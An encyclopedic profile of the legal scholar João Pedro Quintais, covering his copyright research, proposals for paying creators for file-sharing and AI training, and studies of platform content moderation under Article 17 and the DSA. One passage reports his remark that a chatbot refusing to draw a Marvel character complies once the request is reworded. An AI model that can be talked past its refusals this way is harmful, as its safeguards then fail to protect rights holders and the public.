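# João Pedro Quintais: copyright scholar and commentator on AI regulation

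## Education, academic posts and editorial work

João Pedro Quintais (born 1982) is a Portuguese legal scholar who works on copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the Institute for Information Law (IViR), part of Amsterdam Law School at the University of Amsterdam. He first studied file-sharing and how creators could earn money from it. He later studied the EU rules on what platforms must do about their users' uploads, and then generative AI.

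People who follow AI regulation mostly know Quintais through his work on copyright. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Both duties build on older copyright rules that Quintais had already been writing about for years. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), a paper on tracing the output of language models to its sources, cites him for the point that the Act pushes towards standard ways for rights holders to keep their works out of AI training.

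He also writes about the law of online platforms, where he worries about freedom of expression. In a December interview on the website of D-ITP (2025), he said he was "not super worried" about AI, though the speed at which companies roll it out bothered him a bit. He objects to leaving a few American companies to decide what Europeans may post or generate. He thinks simplifying EU rules would help if it made the law clearer, but that merely reducing their number would be a mistake.

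His interest in AI predates ChatGPT. According to the publication list in IViR's *João Quintais*, he co-wrote a blog post on copyright and AI in 2018 and a report on AI and intellectual property for the European Commission in 2020. An earlier version of IViR's *Dr. J.P. Quintais* listed the responsibilities of large platforms third among his research strands. The current version describes that strand as his main one and adds generative AI models to it.

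### Education and doctorate

Quintais studied law at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa. He then took two postgraduate courses at the law school of the Universidade de Lisboa, one on commercial companies and one on information society law, copyright and electronic commerce. He went on to earn a master's degree (LL.M.) in intellectual property and competition law at the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center, where he won a prize. Before joining IViR, he worked in Portugal as a lawyer and legal counsel on intellectual property and information technology. These details come from *João P. Quintais*, an Internet Policy Review author profile from his postdoctoral years, which has no dates for anything before 2012.

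From 2012 to 2016 he did his doctoral research at IViR, and from August to December 2014 he was a visiting researcher at UC Berkeley's law school. His research was part of a larger project, funded by the Dutch Research Council (NWO), on alternatives to copyright enforcement. He published regularly during this period. In 2013 alone he wrote about Portugal's treatment of file-sharing, a court case on music collecting societies and, with the economist Joost Poort, the levies that some countries charge on blank media and devices to compensate for private copying.

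He defended the dissertation, *Copyright in the Age of Online Access*, on 12 January 2017. The University of Amsterdam's register of doctorates (*J.P. Quintais, 1982*) lists P. Bernt Hugenholtz as his supervisor and Lucie Guibault as his assistant supervisor. According to the abstract in IViR's *PhD Defence*, the dissertation examines whether and how EU law could let individuals use works online without permission, in return for payment to creators or rights holders. Kluwer Law International published a commercial edition the same year.

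Hugenholtz is a copyright scholar and professor at the University of Amsterdam. In 2021, colleagues honoured him with a volume of essays on intellectual property and sport, for which Quintais wrote the chapter on whether sports events need more copyright protection. The two have kept writing together since Quintais's doctorate, and their joint work includes an article on whether EU copyright protects works that people make with the help of AI. Guibault spent twenty years at IViR and left for Dalhousie University in Canada in July 2017, according to the Copyright Society.

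Quintais has stayed at IViR ever since. The institute studies information law, the rules on who may make, share, control and see information, and copyright is only one part of it. Alongside his projects, IViR lists others on subjects such as manipulation through personalised online design, algorithms that recommend news, and researchers' access to company data. This range helped Quintais, who began with file-sharing, because the colleagues he needed for work on platforms and fundamental rights were already at the institute.

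### Academic posts

After his doctorate, Quintais became a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer at IViR. His exact start date is unclear, but the earliest dated record of the post is the title slide of his Brussels talk of 20 March 2018, *Defending freedom of expression and European digital culture* (Quintais, 2018). In those years he worked on a study of online piracy around the world, belonged to a research lab on blockchain and society, and won first prize in the 2017 essay competition of ATRIP, an international association of intellectual property scholars, with a paper on hyperlinks.

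Quintais was still a postdoctoral researcher when he spoke by video on 12 November 2020 at a seminar held by CIPIL, the University of Cambridge's centre for intellectual property and information law. By 21 June 2021 he was an assistant professor, according to the conference programme in *Rethinking digital copyright law for a culturally diverse, accessible, creative Europe* (2021).

Quintais was an assistant professor in the academic year 2023–24, when he was a fellow at a Portuguese law school, according to Católica Law's *João Pedro Quintais*. By the December 2025 interview, he was an associate professor, one rank below full professor. His university profiles do not include the date of that promotion.

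Quintais has received two personal grants from the NWO. A Veni grant, for researchers who have recently completed their doctorate, funded his project on platforms' algorithms and freedom of expression from September 2021 to February 2025. A Vidi grant, for more experienced researchers, funds his project on the moderation of AI-generated content from April 2026 to March 2031.

According to his University of Amsterdam profile, he teaches bachelor's, master's and doctoral students and has the formal right to supervise doctorates. He coordinates the master's course on international intellectual property law and IViR's summer course on international copyright. In June 2020 he gave a guest lecture over Zoom on the EU's rules for upload platforms at MIPLC, the Munich centre where he had taken his LL.M. MIPLC's *Article 17 and the New EU Rules on Content-Sharing Platforms* (2020) calls those rules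 the "hottest topic" in EU copyright law. In the interview five years later, he described copyright infringement by generative AI in nearly the same words.

### The Kluwer Copyright Blog

Many lawyers will know Quintais from the Kluwer Copyright Blog before they have read any of his articles. Kluwer Law International, a legal publisher, runs the blog for practitioners in Europe. It carries short columns on new cases, legislation and publications, mostly about European law and occasionally about American law of cross-border interest. By February 2026 the archive held about 1,400 posts. Recent ones range from a Spanish dispute over the design of a streetlamp to the first Italian lawsuit over AI training.

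Quintais is one of four managing editors of the Kluwer Copyright Blog, with Brad Spitz of the firm YS Avocats, Christina Angelopoulos of the University of Cambridge and Alina Trapova of University College London. According to the blog's *About Us*, readers should send substantive questions to these four and enquiries about writing a post to the associate editor, Sara Moran. The blog's *Job Posting* (2014) listed the associate editor's duties as collecting, editing and reviewing guest posts, coordinating the regular contributors, writing posts and helping plan the blog's direction, all in about eight hours a week. The managing editors have no such public job description. Their job is presumably to decide what the blog covers and answer for its quality and, in Quintais's case, also to write a good deal of it.

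The date he took the role is also missing, but he held it by the time of the Cambridge seminar in November 2020. Guibault, then his assistant supervisor, was the blog's editor-in-chief in 2014, which suggests how Quintais may have come to the role.

His most regular contribution is a quarterly roundup of court cases and other developments in EU copyright law, which he writes with Trapova. The first appeared on 7 April 2021, according to IViR's *Trapova, A*, and the latest on 8 October 2026. The titles use "trimester" to mean three months. The series fell behind at least once, in 2025, when a single October post covered two quarters. In June 2025, he also published a review of the blog's posts on AI and copyright.

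The roundups are probably the easiest way into his work for readers outside the field. They also require him to keep up with all of EU copyright law, including the parts unrelated to AI. That helps explain why he tends to treat AI training as one more in a long line of disputes about copying.

### Present roles

Quintais holds a good number of positions besides his post. These are the ones that matter most for his work on AI and platforms:

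- **European Copyright Society.** A group of copyright scholars that publishes opinions on pending court cases and legal reform. In 2015, for example, it commented on a case before the EU's Court of Justice about whether publishers may take a share of the compensation for copying. Quintais is a member and co-wrote its opinion on copyright and generative AI, which appeared on the blog in Wolters Kluwer's listing in February 2025.
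- **DSA Observatory.** An IViR project that began in January 2021 as a centre of expertise on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation of 2022 on the duties of online intermediaries. He sits on its management team. The observatory held its second conference on platform regulation in Amsterdam in February 2026, as Jahangir (2026), in *The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate*, reported.
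- **AlgoSoc.** A research programme on public values in a society that relies on algorithms. He is a member.
- **Glushko & Samuelson Information Law and Policy Lab.** A lab at IViR where students work on questions of information policy. He is co-director.
- **Lisbon Council.** A think tank in Brussels, where he is a senior fellow. It published his 2025 policy brief on copyright and the AI Act.
- **Article 21.** A certified out-of-court dispute settlement body under the DSA. Users who disagree with a platform's decision to remove a post, say, can take the dispute to such a body without going to court, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Quintais co-chairs its academic advisory board. In his Lisbon Council profile the body has the name User Rights.

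The last of these, an advisory seat, overlaps with Quintais's scholarship on out-of-court dispute settlement. IViR's *Quintais, J* lists a piece on the subject from August 2026, and another appeared in December 2025. The seat is a modest tie, and his university profile discloses it, but readers of those pieces should know about it.

### Collaborators

Much of Quintais's work has co-authors, and they change with the subject:

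- **AI and intellectual property:** Hugenholtz and Daniel Gervais of Vanderbilt University, his co-authors on the 2020 report for the European Commission.
- **The AI Act:** Michael Veale, with whom he wrote a long analysis of what the Act demands of providers of general-purpose AI models.
- **Collective management,** in which one organisation licenses many rights holders' works together and distributes the income: Gervais again, as co-editor of the standard-length handbook that Wolters Kluwer's blog presented in its fourth edition in April 2025.
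- **Licensing on upload platforms:** Martin Husovec, on how member states could put the EU's 2019 rules into practice.
- **Platform liability:** Angelopoulos, his fellow editor, on a different answer to online infringement from the one the EU chose.
- **Copyright and content moderation:** Sebastian Schwemer, Christian Katzenbach, Péter Mezei and Thomas Riis, in the EU-funded project reCreating Europe.
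- **Fundamental rights and platforms' terms and conditions:** Naomi Appelman and Ronan Fahy.
- **Income from users' own uploads:** Martin Senftleben and A. Meiring.
- **Economics and surveys:** Poort, Christian Handke and Balázs Bodó, on piracy, levies and what users would pay for.
- **Music sampling:** Bernd Justin Jütte, on the long-running *Pelham* case.
- **Research with text and data:** Sean Flynn, Thomas Margoni and a large international group, who argued in *Science* in 2022 that outdated copyright laws hold research back.

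Few of these people are computer scientists. When his work includes empirical research, economists or communication scholars usually do that part, while he does the legal analysis.

### EU copyright law in brief

Copyright gives authors and other rights holders exclusive rights, so others need permission to copy a work or put it online unless an exception applies, such as the one for quotation. The 2019 Copyright Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790) added two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, which lawyers generally take to include training AI models. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot override it. Article 4 lets anyone mine works to which they have lawful access, for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out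 by expressly reserving the work. One way to opt out is robots.txt, a small file in which a website lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. In Infojustice's *Joao Quintais*, Quintais points to a practical weakness in the opt-out, which depends heavily on whether the public can find out what is in the training data. Each member state must pass its own law to implement a directive, which leaves room for 27 versions, whereas a regulation, such as the AI Act or the DSA, applies directly throughout the EU.

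## Paying creators for online use and for AI training

Quintais's doctoral research started from the problem that copyright owners could not enforce their right to stop people from downloading and sharing songs, films and books without permission. In *Copyright in the Age of Online Access* (2017), he argued that pursuing the many people who did this was impossible or too expensive, and that serious attempts threatened their fundamental rights. Enforcement also alienated file-sharers, who were among the content industries' best customers. Creators got nothing for the unauthorised copying, and in his view the new streaming services did not pay them fairly either.

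Quintais proposed an alternative compensation system, which would legalise non-commercial online use of works and charge for it. He recounted in a conference paper, *Alternative Compensation Models for Large-Scale Non-Commercial Online Use of Works* (2017), that scholars, campaigners and political parties had proposed such schemes since the early 2000s under names like "culture flat-rate", and that bills had reached the parliaments of five countries, including Portugal. The most similar scheme in existing law is the private copying levy.

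### How the system would work

In *Fixing Copyright Reform*, Angelopoulos and Quintais (2019) developed the idea for platforms that host users' uploads. A new EU exception would let private individuals upload copyrighted material for non-commercial purposes, for example in a home-made video set to a pop song. The platform would pay compensation to a national collective management organisation, which would distribute at least half to authors and performers (here the songwriter, the singer and the musicians) and the rest to other rights holders, such as the record company. The platform could pass the cost on to its users if it told them, or cover it from advertising income. Start-ups and platforms with a low turnover would pay nothing.

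Authors and performers could neither waive nor transfer their share. This matters a good deal for his later work on AI. If creators can transfer a right to payment, the publisher or label will tend to ask for it in the contract, and most creators lack the bargaining power to refuse.

The permission leaves out software, databases and probably video games, and it would not cover a film captured from Netflix and uploaded again. Direct monetisation, for example through advertisements tailored to a video's contents, would still need a licence. The platform itself can be a business, since otherwise the scheme would exclude the companies with the money to pay.

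In an earlier version, which Quintais presented in 2015, households would have paid through a surcharge on their internet subscription.

### Five legal models

Schemes like this can have quite different legal bases. In a table on the slides for his 2018 Brussels talk, *Future of creativity in the online environment*, Quintais ranked five models from the least to the most restrictive of the exclusive right.

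| Model | Where the permission comes from | What happens to the exclusive right |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licensing | An organisation licenses the works of rights holders who have joined it | Rights holders keep it and choose to exercise it together |
| Extended collective licensing | The law stretches that licence to cover non-members, who may opt out | Rights holders keep it, but non-members must act to stay outside |
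| Mandatory collective management | Rights holders can license only through an organisation | Scholars disagree on whether it is still an exclusive right |
| Legal licence (statutory or compulsory) | The law itself permits the use | It becomes a right to payment |
| State system | The state rewards creators through a scheme outside copyright | It gives way to the state's reward |

The milder models are easier to introduce but achieve less. Angelopoulos and Quintais thought extended licensing was promising, but they expected it to spread slowly and unevenly, partly because many member states had never used it. An organisation must also represent enough rights holders before the law will extend its licence, and in many countries a music organisation might qualify while one for visual artists would not. For mass uses that nobody can police, Angelopoulos and Quintais therefore preferred a mandatory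 scheme, which could apply throughout the EU and cover everyone's works.

### The three-step test

International treaties and EU law allow exceptions to copyright only if they pass a three-step test. An exception must apply to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. A statutory licence has to pass this test. Quintais does not regard extended licensing with a real opt-out as an exception, so the test does not apply to it. Whether the test applies to mandatory collective management depends on how the dispute in the table is resolved. If the model only regulates how owners exercise their right, it is not an exception and does not have to pass.

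Quintais meets the first step by limiting the scheme to certain users, uses and types of work, and the third by paying fair compensation, which reduces the harm to a reasonable level. The second step is harder to meet because rights holders normally exploit music by selling downloads and streams, and a licence that lets everyone share the same recordings looks like a direct conflict with those sales. He replies that the licence covers only non-commercial use and serves freedom of expression and privacy as well as economic ends. But he concedes that the scheme would probably need a flexible reading of the test, and that some scholars would still find a conflict.

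Two of the scholars whose AI proposals Quintais later criticised made arguments that supported his position at a symposium IViR held in July 2015. According to *Symposium on Alternative Compensation Systems for Digital Copyright* (Quintais, van Velze and colleagues, 2015), Christophe Geiger argued that a compensation system is itself a normal way to exploit a work if it pays rights holders at least as much as exclusive rights do. Martin Senftleben pointed out that the drafters of the three-step test had private copying in mind, which countries now mostly handle through levies. Geiger's argument helps Quintais but is very broad. It would let almost any exception pass the second step if it paid enough, which would make the third step largely redundant.

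Quintais concluded that EU law has room for a statutory licence for non-commercial online use by individuals, and he recommends this model. It would require new legislation. All member states would have to adopt the exception, and it would override contracts and technical locks on files. For lawmakers who found this too ambitious, he listed smaller steps: a scheme for one sector, a voluntary or extended licence, or a recommendation from the European Commission. The legal argument is careful but depends heavily on the flexible reading of the test, and the symposium's participants noted that the test is read strictly in Europe.

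### What Dutch users would pay

Nobody sells a licence to share music freely, so there is no market price on which to base fair compensation. Angelopoulos and Quintais proposed estimating the harm to rights holders from what users would be willing to pay. IViR had already tried to measure this willingness to pay in November 2013, when it ran two surveys with a representative panel of the Dutch population as part of its project on alternatives to copyright enforcement. The first asked people how they obtained music, films and books, legally or otherwise. The second was a discrete choice experiment, in which participants repeatedly choose between packages with different features and prices so that researchers can work out how much participants value each feature.

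The packages varied in the uses they allowed, the types of work they covered, how complete the catalogue was, whether anyone monitored use, how creators shared in the revenue, and the monthly price, from €5 to €30. These features gave 648 possible combinations, which the researchers cut to 90 and arranged in 54 sets of choices. Each participant saw 12 sets and could decline every offer in any of them.

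*Going means trouble and staying makes it double* (Handke, Bodó and Vallbé, 2015) used the answers of 4,986 participants to value a scheme for recorded music. Quintais did not co-write the paper but has since relied on it. Under a mandatory scheme, users would pay an average of €9.25 a month. A monthly surcharge of €1.74 on every Dutch internet subscription would match the revenue of the recorded music market, about €144 million a year. The paper estimated the total gain to users and rights holders at more than €600 million a year. At €1.74 a month, €144 million a year implies about 6.9 million households, and the difference between €1.74 and €9.25 across those households comes to about €620 million a year, which is consistent with that estimate.

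People tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay, on average by a factor of about three according to two reviews that the authors cite. A third of €9.25 is still well above €1.74, so the scheme would still produce a gain, but by the same calculation it would fall to about €110 million. But the authors also assumed that the scheme would eliminate all existing sales of recorded music. In the manuscript of his conference paper, Quintais called this assumption unrealistic and thought the gains were probably larger as a result.

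The project's accounts of the result seem to conflict. The paper's abstract says that a mandatory scheme could raise welfare, but the symposium report says that mandatory schemes generally do not, because willingness to pay varies too much. Presumably the abstract refers to total welfare, which a flat charge can raise even though it leaves every household that values the scheme at less than the fee worse off. Handke found a voluntary scheme the most promising. Its revenue-maximizing price was €23.42 a month, which 23.7% of households would pay.

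Andy Zondervan of the Dutch music rights organisation Buma/Stemra thought that share was rather high, since only 11% of people then paid for a music subscription. The economist Ruth Towse questioned the method because economists normally use it for goods without a market price, and recorded music has one. She thought the real case for such a scheme was fairness rather than efficiency. Handke replied that only 2% of participants had failed to finish the survey. He also acknowledged that the study did not work out how to get the money to the right people, and that the results were promising for films but less so for books. Handke and colleagues urged some caution because the study recorded what people said, not what they did.

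Quintais co-wrote a second paper on who supports such schemes. The researchers sorted the Dutch into five groups, of which "pirates" made up 16% and people who mostly paid for digital culture 6%. These two groups accounted for a disproportionate share of cultural consumption, overlapped so much that the researchers could hardly separate them, and were the most likely to want change. However, 32% of participants rejected every scheme in every round. The surveys are good evidence that heavy users would have paid for a legal way to share in 2013. They are weaker evidence for a compulsory charge on everyone, and more than a decade of streaming has since changed what people compare such schemes with.

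### From file-sharing to AI training

The EU took a different approach in 2019 and made upload platforms liable for what their users post. Generative AI later raised the question of payment again, this time with companies doing the copying. In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, Quintais (2025) called creators' pay probably the most consequential policy concern in the debate and treated the new proposals as successors to the file-sharing schemes.

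Under current law, the obvious route to payment is to opt out of AI training, since a company that wants to train on an opted-out work must negotiate for it. The civil society organisation Communia defended the opt-out as a fair balance between rights holders and developers. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, instead expected a few dominant companies to make artists sign away their "training rights" for little money.

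Quintais largely sides with the critics on the facts so far. AI developers have signed licensing deals with big content owners, as OpenAI did with Axel Springer and the Financial Times, but he found no evidence that these deals raised individual creators' pay. The reason is that only someone who still owns the right to copy a work can opt out of commercial mining and then sell a licence. A novelist or session musician who has transferred that right can do neither, and any money goes to the publisher or producer. The 2019 Copyright Directive contains rules on fair pay in creators' contracts (Articles 18 to 23), but he thinks they can only partly correct the imbalance and doubts that they fit AI training well.

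### Collective licensing and bargaining

An individual illustrator has little hope of negotiating with OpenAI, so collective licensing looks like the natural remedy. Quintais sees five obstacles:

1. Most collective management organisations can license only uses in their own country, or abroad through partner organisations. If the mining happens elsewhere, they may have nothing to license.
2. They may lack a mandate. Their agreements with members may not cover training, or the members may already have transferred the right to a publisher or producer.
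3. The scale is enormous. His example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that he already calls outdated. By his figures it learned from about 570 GB of filtered text, or about 300 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. One organisation's catalogue would be a drop in that ocean, and running the licence could easily cost more than it brought in.
4. These organisations normally license their whole catalogue at once. Now they would have to check, work by work, who has opted out, and it is unclear whether they can.
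5. EU law does not oblige anyone to license training rights collectively, so an organisation can speak only for its members. Extended licensing would get around this, but Quintais knew of no organisation in the EU that met the conditions for it.

The third obstacle seems the most serious, because better contracts or new mandates would not remove it. Quintais suggests that organisations might package their catalogues with high-quality metadata and sell them to AI developers as datasets. That could work for music or news, where good data is scarce and worth paying for, but it would do little for people whose writing is scattered across the web.

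He has more hope for collective bargaining, in which a union or association negotiates terms for creators as a group. He points to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which won protections on AI from the film studios and whose video game performers went on strike over AI in 2024. Bargaining can cover AI outputs and the use of AI tools at work, as well as training. In the EU, the 2019 Copyright Directive names collective bargaining as one way to secure fair pay, and European Commission guidelines from 2022 clarify that certain self-employed people may rely on collective agreements despite competition law.

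This part of the article is less developed than his criticism of licensing, and he says it needs more research. The American unions bargained with companies that hire their members. A developer that collects text from the open web hires none of the authors and has much less reason to negotiate. Bargaining would probably work better with publishers and studios, where creators could claim part of the licensing money those companies already receive.

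### Two proposals for new law

Geiger and Iaia (2023), in *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, would replace the opt-out with a statutory licence. Companies could train commercial models on any work to which they have lawful access, but would have to pay for that use. Either a public authority would supervise compulsory collective management and set the payment, or lawmakers would fix criteria for calculating it. They ground the proposal in human rights, arguing in *The Forgotten Creator* (2024) that the rights to science, culture and artistic freedom support allowing AI development, while creators have their own right to benefit from their work. Their licence is very close in structure to what Quintais proposed for file-sharing.

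He finds it hard to imagine lawmakers agreeing to the proposal, because the EU would have to repeal an opt-out that it adopted only in 2019, pass a new licensing law and set up one or more supervisory bodies. He also finds it unclear who would pay (the developer of the model, the company that builds a product on it, or both) and how to calculate the money and divide it between countries. The obstacles to collective licensing would apply even more strongly to this proposal.

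The political objection is reasonable as a prediction, but it is slightly at odds with his own 2017 licence, which also needed a new EU exception and a lot of new work from collective management organisations. Since then, rights holders have gained the opt-out, which he notes is hard to reconcile with a compulsory scheme.

In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Senftleben focuses on AI outputs rather than training. He is concerned that human authors will lose income because AI systems produce text, music and images faster and more cheaply than people do. He would charge providers a levy, set as a percentage of revenue, on AI systems whose output can replace human work. Providers of systems that only support human creativity would pay nothing. Collective management organisations would spend the money on financial support, training and new opportunities for authors. Quintais's own analysis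 brings out a clear advantage of this proposal, which is that it addresses most creators' main worry, competition from AI outputs, whereas EU law ties payment to the copying that happens in training.

Quintais nevertheless finds this proposal even less feasible. Most AI outputs do not reproduce anyone's protected work, so the levy is not linked closely enough to the use of works and amounts to a tax. He therefore cannot see what harm it would compensate, or how anyone would calculate it. He also fears that it would in effect extend copyright to ideas and styles, which copyright leaves free for anyone to use. The levy would need new infrastructure, ideally including a Europe-wide collective management organisation, which does not exist.

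His best point is that the levy is not linked to the use of works. This is consistent with the scheme he and Angelopoulos had designed, which was meant to keep payment tied to the harm from the permitted use. However, the point is a stronger reason not to call the levy copyright than to reject the levy itself, since a parliament could openly tax AI companies and fund the arts.

He writes that both proposals make a powerful case against the opt-out, give good reasons for putting authors' pay at the centre, and show how collective management could deliver it. He does not expect either to become law as it stands, but he thinks lawmakers could use parts of them.

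In *Win-Win* (2025), Senftleben again argued for removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring that authors get paid, and said that the AI Act fails to do this. According to Infojustice, Geiger again called for statutory remuneration in a June 2025 talk, arguing that the opt-out often fails to benefit creators.

A 175-page study that the European Parliament released in 2025 recommends a new exception for AI training, together with a right to payment that creators cannot waive. This proposal is close to Geiger and Iaia's licence and to the one Quintais designed for file-sharing. The study does not bind members of the Parliament, so the blog headline *European Parliament Demands Unwaivable Right to Fair Pay for Creators* overstates the Parliament's support.

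## Research on content moderation by platforms and AI providers

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes upload platforms such as YouTube liable for their users' posts. Much of Quintais's work since then has dealt with the article's effect on content moderation, meaning anything a platform or AI provider does to remove, block, filter, demote or refuse content.

### How Article 17 works

Under the older rules, a platform that hosted users' videos was generally not liable for infringements it did not know about, provided it took them down once someone told it. Article 17 starts from the opposite end. A platform that gives the public access to its users' uploads is itself using the works in them, so it needs the rights holders' permission. Without permission it is liable, unless it can show that it did all of the following:

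1. It made its best efforts to get permission, for example through a licence from a collective management organisation.
2. It made its best efforts to keep particular works off the service, once the rights holders had supplied the information needed to recognise them.
3. When it received a properly reasoned notice, it quickly removed the work and made its best efforts to stop it from coming back.

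Platforms that are less than three years old and have a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

Article 17 also protects users. Under paragraph 7, the cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not keep lawful uploads offline. Every member state must let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms must also offer a complaints procedure in which a human reviews the decision. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing uploads, but they must ensure that lawful ones stay available.

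### Why filters struggle with lawful uses

If someone uploads a video that mocks a pop star over thirty seconds of the star's own song, a typical filter turns the soundtrack into a digital fingerprint and finds a match in a database of fingerprints from record companies. It cannot tell that the video is a parody. *Impact of content moderation practices and technologies on access and diversity* (Schwemer, Katzenbach and colleagues, 2023), a report that Quintais co-wrote, concluded that such tools cannot protect the uses listed in paragraph 7.

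In its 2021 guidance on Article 17, the European Commission said that restoring a wrongly blocked video after a complaint would not be enough, and that automated blocking should in principle be limited to manifestly infringing uploads. Poland had asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul part of the article. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, thought that a negligible number of wrongly blocked uploads would not make a filter unlawful, but that platforms should not use the available technology if it could not avoid a significant number. He also accepted that protecting rights holders effectively could sometimes justify some over-blocking, which is probably the best legal argument for stronger filtering. In April 2022 the Court dismissed Poland's case, but held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible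 with freedom of expression.

Neither the Advocate General nor the Commission specified an acceptable error rate. Schwemer and colleagues argue that a percentage would not be enough, because the number of wrong decisions and the harm each one does also matter. A filter that errs once in a thousand decisions still makes 100,000 mistakes in 100 million, and a wrongly blocked satirical video has lost most of its point if it is restored two weeks after an election.

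Machine learning could judge context better than fingerprinting, but Quintais, Schwemer and Thomas Margoni studied one drawback. A system trained on biased or inaccurate data may repeat those faults when deciding what to block, and property rights in the data may make the faults harder to find and correct. The technical argument against filters has weakened since the report came out in January 2023, because current AI models are much better than fingerprinting at recognising a joke. The case against filters now rests more on bias and on whether outsiders can check the decisions.

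### What the reCreating Europe project found

The report was one of two large outputs from Quintais's work package in reCreating Europe, which ran for 39 months from January 2020. The first, by Quintais, Mezei and colleagues, appeared in August 2022 and mapped the law and the platforms' own rules.

Experts in ten member states completed two questionnaires, one on the situation before the deadline for implementing the directive and one on the national laws that followed. Some of the differences were large enough for the team to doubt that Article 17 had harmonised the field. The researchers also examined the public rules of 15 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, Mastodon and FanFiction, and traced how the rules of six had changed since launch. They then compared three automated systems: YouTube's Content ID, Meta's Rights Manager and Audible Magic, which several platforms use.

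The rules had multiplied, spread across more kinds of documents and become harder to find and understand. Platforms and large rights holders had gained control at the expense of ordinary users and creators, though not equally on every service.

In the second report, the researchers tried to measure the consequences. They first went through the transparency reports of seven platforms for 2012 to 2021. Twitter had published copyright removals since 2012, but YouTube began only in 2021, and Facebook and Instagram had never disclosed how often users disputed a claim. The number of copyright notices that Facebook received almost doubled between 2019 and 2021. Such figures do not show how many removals were correct.

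Schwemer and colleagues then checked a sample of 91,000 YouTube videos and found that almost 3.8% had been blocked or deleted in the EU between 2019 and 2022. An earlier study by Joanne Gray and Nicolas Suzor had attributed the loss of about 1% of videos to copyright moderation. Comparing the two figures is unreliable because YouTube's data interface no longer gave the reason for a video's removal, as it had for the earlier study. Schwemer and colleagues excluded cases with another known cause, such as the ban on Russian channels after the invasion of Ukraine, but could not verify the cause of the rest. Categories such as music, film and entertainment lost the most videos, as in earlier research on copyright takedowns. Copyright therefore plausibly explains many of the losses, but the findings do not establish how many.

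They also compared the diversity of YouTube channels in four countries in 2019 and 2022. By their measure, it declined in Estonia, Germany and France and rose slightly in Ireland. The changes did not correspond to when each country implemented Article 17, so they are poor evidence that the article affected diversity.

The project's clearest recommendation was that future laws should require platforms to give researchers access to data. Germany had already included a clause for researchers in its version of Article 17. The report also recommended that lawmakers treat the quality of the first decision separately from the remedies for a bad one. Thomas Riis contributed the idea of "rough justice". Since platforms cannot hold a full trial over every video, he considered what minimum of fair procedure they should provide instead.

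### Who protects users' rights

Senftleben, Quintais and Meiring were more critical in a 2023 article on users' uploads, arguing that the EU has outsourced the protection of human rights. The law requires platforms and the creative industry to respect freedom of expression when they filter, but relies on users to complain about violations. The researchers argue that most users never will, so violations stay hidden and a small number of complaints can be mistaken for proof that the system works.

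They also criticised how advertising income is allocated when a video isn't blocked. On a service like YouTube, a rights holder whose song appears in an upload can often leave it online and take the advertising income. The rights holder then earns money from the user's creative work as well as from the song, while the user gets nothing. EU law leaves these arrangements mostly to the platforms' own rules.

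The point about complaints is persuasive but hard to test, because an accurate filter would also produce few complaints. Researchers would have to examine the blocked videos to tell which explanation is right, which is another reason for the data access that reCreating Europe recommended. Rights holders also complain about the older system, which required them to report the same song each time someone uploaded it.

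Quintais extended his research on content moderation beyond copyright in his Veni project, which ended in February 2025. IViR's *Responsible Algorithms* gives the research question as how to understand and evaluate platforms' responsibility for algorithmic moderation in EU law while safeguarding freedom of expression and due process. He planned case studies on terrorist content, hate speech and copyright infringement, and an analysis of platforms' terms of use and community guidelines.

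In a 2023 article, Quintais, Naomi Appelman and Ronan Fahy examined Article 14 of the DSA. Platforms remove a lot of lawful content because it breaks their own terms, and until recently EU law barely regulated this. Article 14 now requires platforms to apply their terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights. The three scholars thought this could in principle let users invoke those rights against a private company, which normally owes them no such duty, but only if regulators and courts tied the vague words "due regard" to existing human rights standards.

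### From platforms to AI providers

The Vidi project, which runs from April 2026 until 2031, covers similar questions about generative AI. The legal part is about how the AI Act and the DSA fit together and how both relate to the special rules on copyright and disinformation. The empirical part compares what AI providers promise in their moderation policies with what their systems do. The normative part is about what the law should protect, and is meant to lead to policy recommendations. According to IViR, Vidi grants are worth up to €850,000 and also allow the holder to build a research group. IViR lists no results from the project so far.

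In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) developed ways to audit how chatbots moderate election-related questions across languages and interfaces.

Quintais explained his motives in the December 2025 interview with D-ITP. The speed of AI deployment bothers him because Europeans are in effect testing the products while the companies improve them. His example was AI companions that take the place of psychologists before anyone has tested their effect on mental health. He also argued that companies respond mainly to economic incentives and want to stay out of trouble, so platforms adjust if President Trump wants less moderation of conservative speech. He would rather have the EU first decide which speech it wants to protect and then regulate accordingly.

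He also said that the guardrails on AI systems are often weak. A chatbot may refuse to draw a Marvel character, then draw it when the user rewords the request. He fears that without research into what providers do in practice, there will be "a compliance theatre", in which they make a show of complying and escape real enforcement.

His call for simpler rules follows from this, because the EU still lacks "foundational clarity" after what he called a tsunami of digital regulation. There is some tension in his position, though, since most political deepfakes are legal, as he says, and a legislature that tells companies which legal speech to allow could also threaten freedom of expression. His work on Article 14 suggests a way to avoid this, in which the law limits how companies enforce their own rules without writing those rules.

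### A political deepfake on a social network

An example illustrates the gap he describes. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, is available both on its own and inside the social network X. Suppose a user on X asks it for a realistic video of a party leader taking a bribe. The video would be a deepfake, an AI-made likeness of a real person that looks genuine. Suppose also that it is satire and breaks no national law.

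| What happens | Who is responsible | Main EU rules | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok refuses | xAI | The DSA lets users challenge restrictions on content they have supplied | Whether a refusal to generate something counts |
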